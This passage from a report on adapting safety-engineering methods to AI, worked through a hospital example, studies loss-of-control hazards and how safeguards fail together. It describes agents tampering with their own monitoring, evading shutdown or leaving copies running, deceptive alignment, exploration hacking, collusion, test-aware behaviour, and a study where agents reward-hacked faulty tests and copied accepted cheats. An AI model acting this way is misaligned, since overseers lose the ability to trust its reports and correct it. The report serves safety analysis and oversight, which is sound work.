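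Other researchers had already outlined a safety case for the same scenario without using STPA. Mylius compared the two and found that STPA made explicit several causes that the outline should address. This is a weak test of the method, as Mylius largely acknowledges, because the outline was never meant to be exhaustive and some other systematic method might have found the same causes. A fair comparison would give two similar teams the same system and amount of time, and let only one use STPA.

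Mylius chose the hazard "LLM agent transmits sensitive data to external entities". This suits the study's narrow aim, but it names one component, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. A company that worded it as "sensitive data leave the company without permission" would also consider an employee with a stolen password.

Cost is a common objection to STPA. Mylius responds by citing a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

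### A frontier AI developer as the system

In the largest of these studies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a generic company that builds the most capable models and uses an AI agent to write its own code. They based the company on public documents, so the results do not describe any real one.

Their six losses are the company's intellectual property, its ethical standards or safety policies, its reputation, its revenue or share value, its compliance with the law, and human control over its infrastructure or code. Carlucci and colleagues leave out loss of life because they treat it as a loss to society, which they place outside the system boundary. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it also means that harm to outsiders counts only if it leads to one of the six losses. A regulator repeating the exercise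 would probably start from different losses.

They identified eight hazards:

1. The AI system has more permissions than its task requires.
2. The company puts the AI system's work into use without an effective independent check.
3. Only automated filters decide which critical monitoring data reach a human.
4. The safeguards do not match what the model can actually do or how independently it acts.
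5. The AI system's task goes beyond what anyone has validated it for.
6. The AI system works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
7. The AI system influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data behind its own evaluation.
8. The company's systems depend on one another in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

Each hazard has three constraints, which cover preventing it, getting out of it, and recovering after a loss. The analysis then covers seven control actions. In one unsafe case, the safety team shuts down the AI agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have seen the problem but needed too many approvals, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. Either can happen without anything breaking. Several other scenarios describe the problem of corrigibility in engineering terms, such as a shutdown procedure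 that needs the cooperation of the program it is shutting down, or a program that leaves copies or helpers running after it stops.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two companion methods. STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) applies the same ideas to a written plan, before there is a system to examine. The analyst checks whether each control loop in the plan is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) starts with everyday work. The analyst breaks the work into activities, such as writing code and reviewing it, and considers what happens when several of them vary within their normal range at the same time. Unlike STPA, which identifies potentially unsafe commands, FRAM identifies problems that can build up even when every control works as designed.

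For STECA, they used published safety policies, risk reports and laws as the plan. This produced about 50 points on which the plan was incomplete or possibly inconsistent. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the rules on what a deployed model may access up to date
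- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work elsewhere, when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's AI law SB 53 requires both the risk assessments and the incident reports. The documents also name an officer who can approve a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but they don't name anyone who can cut back its use. Real companies may well have people for all these jobs, but an outsider can't tell from the documents. This matters most for duties that the law imposes.

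The FRAM analysis identified four patterns. In one, the company upgrades its model overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old one. In another, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code, then checks whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the code is good. The other two develop more slowly. Small relaxations of the rules can add up, and the agent's past work can become the standard for judging its new work. All four are plausible, but confirming them would require records of how people actually work, which only the companies have. FRAM assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it would not suit an agent trying to evade its monitors.

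### Different analysts and missing hazards

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record analysts' judgments so that others can challenge them but do not remove the need for judgment. Rismani and colleagues also note that analysts' values affect the result. A hospital could have two teams do the analysis separately and compare their tables. Where the tables differ, the teams have probably made different assumptions about the ward.

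No version of STPA guarantees a complete list of unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this means only that any unsafe command will fit one of them. Analysts can still miss a command that isn't in their diagram. If the hospital's AI system discovers that it can order drugs directly through the pharmacy's software, the analysts' tables will have no row for "order drugs". Unlike a valve, an AI agent with access to other software might find new control actions. Analysts therefore need to redraw the diagram whenever the system gains a tool or a more capable model.

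Language models can make the search wider and cheaper. Hong and colleagues' model generated hazards for all 145 losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. Carlucci and colleagues had one model generate about 250 loss scenarios and a second sort them into 35 types, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis or a report released with unresolved errors. A hospital that used a language model to look for hazards would need people to check its list and consider what it leaves out.

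Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their STPA framework would apply to more advanced AI. They add in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that there can be no evidence on this yet and that the framework does not attempt to address alignment.

### Why loss of control has no reliable probability

STPA finds hazards but does not estimate how likely they are. Other methods estimate likelihood by dividing a threat into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. Researchers have begun to apply this approach to cyberattacks that use AI, for which they have a standard catalog of attack steps and decades of records. Carlucci and colleagues explain that the same approach fails for loss of control because there is no established way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of models' tendency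 to misbehave are still too immature to provide the probabilities.

Even if experts agreed on the steps leading to a catastrophe, the uncertainty about each step would multiply. Suppose there were five steps, and experts could say only that each had between a 1 and a 50 percent chance of following from the one before. The combined probability would then lie somewhere between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 32. A clean record is as weak a guide to the risk here as in the hospital. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, which is unlikely while the models keep changing, five years without one would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance as high as 45 percent a year.

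Leveson and Thomas would probably not see the lack of probability estimates as a great loss. They report that engineers on real projects often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there is a reasonable way for them to happen. One manufacturer calculated that a cell in its aircraft batteries would vent hot gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

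But someone with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. STPA lets the analyst rank hazards by the losses they lead to, but this doesn't help the hospital, where H-1, H-2 and H-3 all lead to the same loss. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards and leave this to developers, who have the incident records. The hospital can use its own records for H-1 by counting how often a severely ill patient waited too long for a doctor. It has no such count for H-3, since staff may never have tried to overrule the system when it mattered. It could at least hold regular drills in which staff practise overruling it.

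## Using failure-mode analysis and checking that safeguards fail independently

A hospital that can't rank its hazards with STPA may use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which gives every possible failure a score. The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s, and carmakers, aerospace firms and hospitals still use it. In FMEA, the analyst starts with the parts of a system and works out what harm each could cause, whereas in STPA the analyst starts with the harm and looks at how the parts interact.

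### Filling in the worksheet

*FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), and *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describe the same main steps for the method. *Beyond the ML Model* applies FMEA to AI image generators.

1. Gather people with different jobs, such as doctors, nurses, software engineers and pager technicians, and agree on how much of the system to cover.
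2. List what each part has to do, as a verb and a noun ("send call").
3. For each function, list the failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong.
4. Write down the effect of each failure mode and score its *severity* from 1 to 10. If there are several effects, score the worst.
5. Find the causes and score the *occurrence*, from 1 for very rare to 10 for very frequent.
6. List the controls that might reveal the failure and score the *detection*. A high score is bad here, since 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure.
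7. Multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number* (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. Work on the highest numbers first, then score again.

In ASQ's example, a manufacturer found failure modes in its tablet packaging with RPNs above 125 and made changes until every RPN was below 125.

Here are two rows for the hospital, with invented scores:

| Part and function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
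|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paging transmitter: send call | Sends nothing | A severely ill patient waits without a doctor | Worn power supply | Weekly test | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| AI system: summarize case | Pads the summary with old history | A doctor loses a few minutes on a routine case | Long-winded notes in the training data | Doctors' complaints | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

The first row's product is 9 × 2 × 5 and the second's is 3 × 6 × 5. Both equal 90, so a team working down the list would give the same urgency to a failure that can kill a patient and one that wastes a doctor's time.

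*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains what is wrong with multiplying the scores, which only put failures in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. The product can also take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, and a one-point change in a score affects it more in some rows than in others. If the hospital team raised both severities by one point, the transmitter would score 10 × 2 × 5, or 100, and the padded summary 4 × 6 × 5, or 120, so the summary would outrank a failure with the worst possible severity.

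The engineering body SAE International added an alternative called "action priority" to its FMEA standard in 2021. It gives severity the most weight and detection the least. A hospital could get much of the benefit by sorting its rows by severity first.

### What counts as a failure mode

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives the example of a bearing, whose failure modes are cracking and breaking. Poor lubrication would be a cause, and a stopped engine would be an effect. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), for decades a standard reference, similarly defines a failure mode as how a failure is observed. Separating modes from causes and effects is useful because their remedies differ. Better lubrication deals with the cause, an inspection can find the crack, and a spare engine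 limits the effect.

Alignment researchers use the term more loosely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) fills in an FMEA row for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's outputs steer its training. The failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. This is fairly close to the engineers' sense, since it names a way the training can fail to do its job. But nobody can see deceptive alignment the way a mechanic sees a crack, and the example puts the chance of detection at "extremely low", which would be a 10 on the worksheet.

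Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, move further from engineering usage. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One of their conditions is that checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. An engineer would call that a cause, or would say that the technique was working outside its operational design domain. If someone copied such conditions into the "failure mode" column of a worksheet, they would have nothing left to write under "cause", and the worksheet would not describe what the failure looks like to the people who need to notice it.

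### Random and systematic failures

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA on AI at all. Engineers developed the method for hardware, which fails at random, so an occurrence score can summarize the records of thousands of similar transmitters. But software failures are systematic. In Khlaaf's example, two processes wrongly use the same data at the same time, and the program fails whenever that timing occurs. The Department of Defense standard also states that it does not apply to software.

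This difference affects how the hospital scores an AI system that learned to be careful only when a doctor is present. If managers cut a night shift and severe cases with no doctor present rise from 5 to 100 in every 1,000, the failure becomes 20 times as common, even though the software hasn't changed. Unlike the transmitter's occurrence score, which describes the device itself, the AI system's score mostly reflects how often the ward produces the circumstances in which it fails.

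Redundancy also protects less against the AI system's failures than against a transmitter's. If a transmitter fails on one call in 5,000, adding a second with its own power supply would cut the rate to one in 25 million, provided the two fail independently. A second copy of the AI system would not fail independently, because it would take the same shortcuts with the same patients.

Khlaaf also points out that FMEA targets defects in single components, and would use it only within a broader framework that covers how the whole system behaves.

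These objections are strong against the scores but weaker against the list of failure modes, because engineers can ask how a function could go wrong without knowing its failure rate.

### FMEA as a checklist

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues show that the list can be useful even without failure rates. They examined how developers prepare training data for an image generator, which involves six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive records and removing text that isn't in English. For each step, they asked whether the filter could fail completely, do too little, do too much, or do something nobody intended. They found 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. Several were already well known, but the researchers had not seen any discussion of how a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use, so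 that the finished product would serve artists from those groups badly.

The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each such analysis. The team also ran STPA on the same process. This found some of the same problems and others that FMEA had missed, such as the responsible-AI team delivering its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they present the results as an illustration.

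A hospital could put the same four questions to "call a doctor":

- *Complete failure:* no calls go out.
- *Too little:* calls go out for adults but not for children.
- *Too much:* calls go out about nearly everyone.
- *Unintended:* calls go to a doctor who is off duty.

These questions are worth asking even when they seem obvious, because experienced teams do miss obvious failures. Shebl and colleagues had two teams at English hospitals carry out FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of kinds the teams had not listed, and 7 of those 9 were omitted doses. Asking "what if this step doesn't happen at all?" at each step would probably have caught them. The teams' scores also had little relation to how often the reported incidents had happened, though this is weaker evidence because staff report only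 a small fraction of errors.

The researchers recommend that hospitals keep the part of the analysis in which people from different jobs talk through a process together, and warn against making lower RPNs the goal. For an AI system, it makes sense to go further and replace the occurrence score with a description of the circumstances that trigger the failure, such as "severe case, no doctor present", because a description is more useful to testers than a score such as 6.

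Even the checklist takes time that hospitals may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that in a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. They dropped 7 of the other topics because participants were too busy.

### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Each FMEA row covers one failure. Under the Department of Defense standard, analysts should list every *single failure point*, an item whose failure makes the system fail because nothing else compensates for it. The usual remedy is *defense in depth*, the use of several safeguards that can each prevent the harm if the others fail.

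Suppose the hospital has three safeguards against a missed severe illness. A second AI system reviews the first's decisions, an alarm sounds when vital signs cross fixed limits, and a nurse checks the charts. Each misses 10 percent of the cases it should catch. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 percent of those cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once. For example, they may all rely on the same patient record, and someone has entered another patient's readings in it. The calculation changes:

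- The shared cause accounts for a fifth of 10 percent, so all three fail together in 2 percent of cases.
- The remaining failures, 8 percent for each safeguard, are still independent. They coincide in about 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 of cases, or 0.05 percent.
- The total is about 2.05 percent, roughly 20 times the figure for independent safeguards.

Nearly all of that total comes from the shared cause, so reducing that cause helps more than adding another safeguard that is exposed to it. A fourth safeguard that relied on the same record would lower the total only to about 2.00 percent. Halving the shared fraction, perhaps by giving the alarm its own sensors, would lower it to about 1.07 percent without a new safeguard.

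Engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor* and routinely use it in the nuclear, railway and process industries to estimate the risk of common-cause failures. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt it to redundant software in digital control systems in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. They look for both a shared cause and a *coupling mechanism*, which is whatever allows that cause to reach several components at once. In the hospital, the cause is the wrong entry and the coupling mechanism is the shared record. Removing either would help, and the coupling mechanism is often easier to find in advance.

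### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers increasingly describe their safety work as defense in depth. Dung and Mai point out that this approach depends heavily on how correlated the failures of different techniques are. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail together 10 percent of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time.

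Dung and Mai used theory and the existing literature to assess whether each of seven alignment techniques would still work under seven adverse conditions. One of these conditions is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many unrelated areas. The table below uses the judgments from the version they published in 2026. "Holds" means that the condition does not threaten the technique, and "too costly" means that developers would be unwilling or unable to accept the technique's financial cost or loss of performance.

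| Technique | Too costly | Abilities leap ahead | Early deception | AI systems collude | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (people rate outputs) | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| RLAIF (an AI rates outputs by written principles) | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
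| Debate (two AIs argue before a human judge) | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering (developers alter concepts inside the model) | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals) | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification (a person splits up hard tasks for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result) | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

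RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap, but they share five of the seven failure conditions, and Dung and Mai conclude that relying on only these three carries a high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification do best technically but cost so much that private companies are unlikely to adopt them, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each holds in conditions where the other fails. The main exception is dangerous generalization, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

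The combination looks less reassuring when the two rows are read as layers. Leaving cost aside, each condition defeats at least one of the techniques, so the developer has at most one working safeguard when any of them arises. If early deception and collusion arise together, both techniques fail. This is plausible, since two deceptive debaters would have an obvious reason to collude.

Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and the cells are judgments rather than measurements. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which they say in the discussion may be prone to deception and collusion but mark in the table as safe from both. The matrix can't be used to calculate a beta factor because it doesn't include estimates of how likely the conditions are. It is most useful as a worksheet for developers who plan to combine several techniques. They can fill in the rows with current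 evidence and look for columns where every entry is "fails".

### AI judges that share mistakes

One common safeguard is to have an AI system judge another's work, and researchers have measured how much different models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. The overlap is also greater among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. This is a problem because people defer more to AI judges as the judges improve.

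In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same answer, since 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) is about 3.5. By that formula, a panel with the same correlation can never be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges, however many are added.

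Switching to a different kind of judge may not make failures much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, specialized decision models and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show whether the cause is the judges' training, overly literal reading, or the human ratings used as the standard.

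### When one failure causes the next

Safeguards can also fail together because one failure causes another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows this happening among AI agents working as a team. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The agents' instructions were not to cheat the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Other agents worked in teams and shared a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check had labeled every submission that passed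 the visible tests "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

If three agents work independently and each cheats 7 percent of the time, all three cheat in roughly 0.03 percent of cases (0.07³). If they work in turn and each sees the previous agent's accepted cheat, all three cheat in roughly 6 percent of cases (0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94), so the second and third agents add almost no protection.

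Copies of a model can still be useful checks on one another. In one experiment Vaid had another copy of gpt-5.6-luna review the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the review did not remove the coupling mechanism, which was the record. The rejected cheats stayed in it, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

Breaking the coupling seems to work better. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes and started a new problem, exposure to an accepted cheat made little difference (39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent without exposure). Warnings from honest agents also helped, but much less once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82 percent still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat carried no label. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

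Mixing models might help as well. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a developer can't assume that a model that avoids copying cheats in one setting will do so in another. Vaid's experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

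### Testing safeguards together

The hospital can check its safeguards for shared failures by running them on the same cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. Suppose the AI reviewer and the alarm each miss 100 of 1,000 severe cases that specialists have already diagnosed. If the two fail independently, their misses should overlap on about 10 cases. If a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause, the overlap should be about 27 cases, 20 from the common cause and the rest from coincidence. Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the difference, because each would score 90 percent either way.

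The hospital should study the cases that both safeguards missed, since these may reveal what the safeguards have in common. The test set has to include the circumstances that could make both fail, such as a wrong entry in the patient record. The hospital should also run the test with the safeguards connected as they are on the ward. If the AI reviewer normally sees whether the alarm has sounded, it may have learned to check less carefully when the alarm is silent, and a test that hides the alarm from it would not detect this.

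## Turning a claim of alignment into a safety case

Once the hospital has finished its hazard analysis and tested its safeguards together, someone has to decide whether the AI system may go on the wards. Engineers support such decisions with a safety case, which combines the analyses and test results into one argument.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and gas companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, and the construction industry did so for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. Under safety-case regulation, the regulator sets goals and each company has to argue that it meets them, because detailed rules could soon fall out of date in a fast-changing industry.

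### From "aligned" to a claim that people can check

Suppose the medical company tells the hospital that its model is aligned. No test could settle this, because the company hasn't named a use, a harm or a standard. The hospital has to supply all of these (the figures here are invented):

- *System:* version 3 of the AI system, together with the ward staff and paging equipment around it
- *Use:* adults on the general wards, with the current staffing, until a review in six months
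- *Harm:* a patient is severely ill and no doctor knows how ill
- *Limit:* this lasts over 30 minutes for no more than 5 in 1,000 severely ill patients

The claim no longer uses the word "aligned" because it is now about how well the whole ward looks after its patients. Whether the AI system has learned the right goal still matters, but only as one reason to believe the claim. A full safety case would need similar claims for the other hazards, such as doctors getting more calls than they can answer.

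Someone also has to justify the limit of 5 in 1,000. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the hospital could stop adding safeguards once the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Its managers would then accept the risk that remains, called the *residual risk*, and record why.

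### Two ways to write the argument down

*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is a kind of flow chart. Rectangles hold *goals*, which are claims like the one above. Parallelograms hold *strategies*, which explain how smaller goals add up to a larger one. At the bottom are *solutions*, which refer to data or test results. Other symbols record context and assumptions, and one marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. Here is a small GSN case for the hospital in table form:

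| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G-1 | No more than 5 in 1,000 severely ill patients wait over 30 minutes before a doctor knows how ill they are |
| Context | Version 3, adults on the general wards, current staffing, next six months |
| Strategy | Show that the AI system catches nearly all severe cases and that ward staff catch most of the rest |
| Goal G-2 | The AI system calls a doctor to at least 95 percent of severely ill patients |
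| Solution for G-2 | In a replay of 400 severe cases, it called a doctor to 388 |
| Goal G-3 | The AI system makes the same decision whether or not a doctor is present |
| Solution for G-3 | Testers ran 3,000 severe cases both ways, and no decision changed |
| Goal G-4 | Ward staff find at least 9 in 10 of the severe cases that the AI system misses |
| Solution for G-4 | In 50 drills, staff found 46 |
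| Goal G-5 | Every call reaches a doctor in time (no support yet, because the new pagers have not arrived) |
| Assumption | The AI system behaves in tests as it does on the ward |

If the AI system misses 5 percent of severe cases and the staff miss a tenth of those, doctors will not hear of 5 in every 1,000 severe cases in time. That is the whole limit, so there is no room for lost calls. The evidence for G-4 is also weaker than it looks. The staff found 46 of 50, or 92 percent, but with so few drills their true miss rate could be as high as 17 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In that case the total would be nearly 9 in 1,000. The hospital therefore has to run more drills, improve its safeguards or make a weaker claim.

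A good case also lists doubts that the numbers don't capture. For example, the staff may have looked harder because they expected a drill, or they may grow less careful as they come to trust the AI system. In GSN, a small black square beside a step links to a separate argument about how much confidence that step deserves.

The other common notation is *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE). Its distinctive element is the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. G-3 would look like this:

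- *Claim:* The AI system makes the same decision whether or not a doctor is present.
- *Evidence:* Testers ran 3,000 severe cases both ways, and no decision changed.
- *Argument:* If a doctor's presence changed more than 1 in 1,000 decisions, the testers would very probably have seen it happen. This holds only if the cases resemble those on the ward and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

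Writers of a safety case can mistakenly leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim because the evidence seems sufficient by itself. Feakins and colleagues found this mistake in a published CAE (claims, arguments, evidence) template for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The template places evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

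### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the 95 percent upper bound on how often a doctor's presence changes a decision, given no changes in 3,000 trials. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no change would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and at any higher rate it would be lower. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise it to about 1.6 in 1,000.

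The bound does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

The trials have to resemble real use. About 20 of every 1,000 patients in this hospital are severely ill, so 3,000 ordinary patients would include only 60 severe cases. A clean record on those 60 would give a bound of about 1 in 20 for severe cases. The testers used only severe cases to avoid this problem, but the hospital sees just 20 a week and would need almost three years to collect 3,000. If they borrow records from other hospitals, someone has to argue that the patients there are similar enough.

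The trials also have to be independent. If the testers took 300 patients and reworded each record ten times, the ten versions of a record might all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the testers would have only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1 in 100.

Finally, the bound describes only the system's behavior in tests. If the system can recognize a test and behaves differently on the ward, more trials of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

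Even a valid bound can be too weak for a widely used product. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this hospital might have about one changed decision a year among its severe cases. If 500 similar hospitals bought the system, together they might have about 500 a year.

### Four kinds of argument for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the first frameworks for frontier AI safety cases. It suggests limiting the chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, to, for example, 0.1 percent while a model is in use. This equals the hospital's 1 in 1,000 but is far stricter, because it covers the whole period of use rather than a single decision. If a model handles a million tasks in that period and any of them could cause a catastrophe, the chance per task must be no more than about 1 in a billion. Testers would need 3 billion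 trials without a failure to show this.

Testing alone is therefore not enough. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could use. The hospital examples below concern a harmful drug order rather than a catastrophe.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Hospital example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The AI system doesn't know enough about drugs to order them | Testers may not find the best way to draw out the model's abilities |
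| Control | The model could not cause one given the safeguards around it | A pharmacist must approve every order | The model or its users may get around the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The AI system could order a harmful drug but won't | Rare or new situations may trigger bad behavior that tests missed |
| Deference | Credible AI advisors judge the model to be safe | A trusted second AI system approves the first | Someone has to show that the advisor deserves trust |

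Inability arguments are the simplest. A red team lists strategies for causing a catastrophe and designs smaller tasks that any such strategy would require. The developer trains the model on those tasks, and if the model still fails them, it probably cannot carry out the strategies either. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as models become more capable.

Only the trustworthiness argument directly claims that the model is aligned, although deference depends on the same claim about the advisor. A developer who can prove inability or control has a safety case even though the model's goals may be wrong, which is useful because trustworthiness is harder to establish. One way to argue for trustworthiness is to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely unless the model is deliberately waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, and then that it is not doing so. Clymer and colleagues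 think that justifying advanced systems this way will probably require fundamental research advances. They rated 16 arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

### A case that rests on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, developed a trustworthiness argument in detail. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate with another AI system before a human judge. The company would have to defend four claims:

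1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in no more than a small, stated share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the share of errors low.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

These claims restate "the agent is aligned" as a limit on its error rate. The fourth claim depends on the setting, in which one copy of the agent answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data center with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data center.

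Buhl and colleagues call a setting "low-stakes" if a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before more training corrects the agent. If the worst possible answer wastes 10 hours of work and the company retrains the agent after every 20 answers, it can lose at most 200 hours before each correction. The hospital could not use this argument, because one missed patient may die.

The first claim is especially uncertain. An agent might avoid certain winning strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them, a problem known as *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. The second claim could fail if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in practice. Buhl and colleagues believe a new form of debate avoids this problem, but only under a further assumption. They say nobody can yet make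 a strong alignment argument from their sketch.

### The York group's BIG argument

Habli, Hawkins and their colleagues at the University of York start from the use of AI rather than from the model. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the argument has four linked parts:

- an ethical argument about who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep enough control over their own lives
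- a safety argument for the whole system, including staff and equipment
- a technical argument for an AI model with one specific purpose
- a technical argument for a general-purpose model, where the system uses one

The links let a reader trace a harm to a decision about the model. In one of Habli and colleagues' examples, an AI system recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended a large change in 35 percent of 2,160 cases, compared with 3 percent for doctors treating the same cases. The researchers added a training penalty for large changes and gave the model information about the relative change in dose. The retrained model recommended them in 8 percent of cases.

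This is much better evidence than a general claim that the model is aligned, because it concerns a specific hazard and shows what the researchers did about it. But 8 percent is more than twice the doctors' rate, so a safety case would have to justify the difference or call for more work.

For general-purpose models, the York group adapts Clymer and colleagues' four arguments. The group treats abilities such as hiding behavior during tests as a concern in any use, but would not label a model "safe" or "unsafe" on this basis. It would seek high confidence that the model does not behave this way, then assess safety once it knows how the model will be used.

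### The charge that these cases start too late

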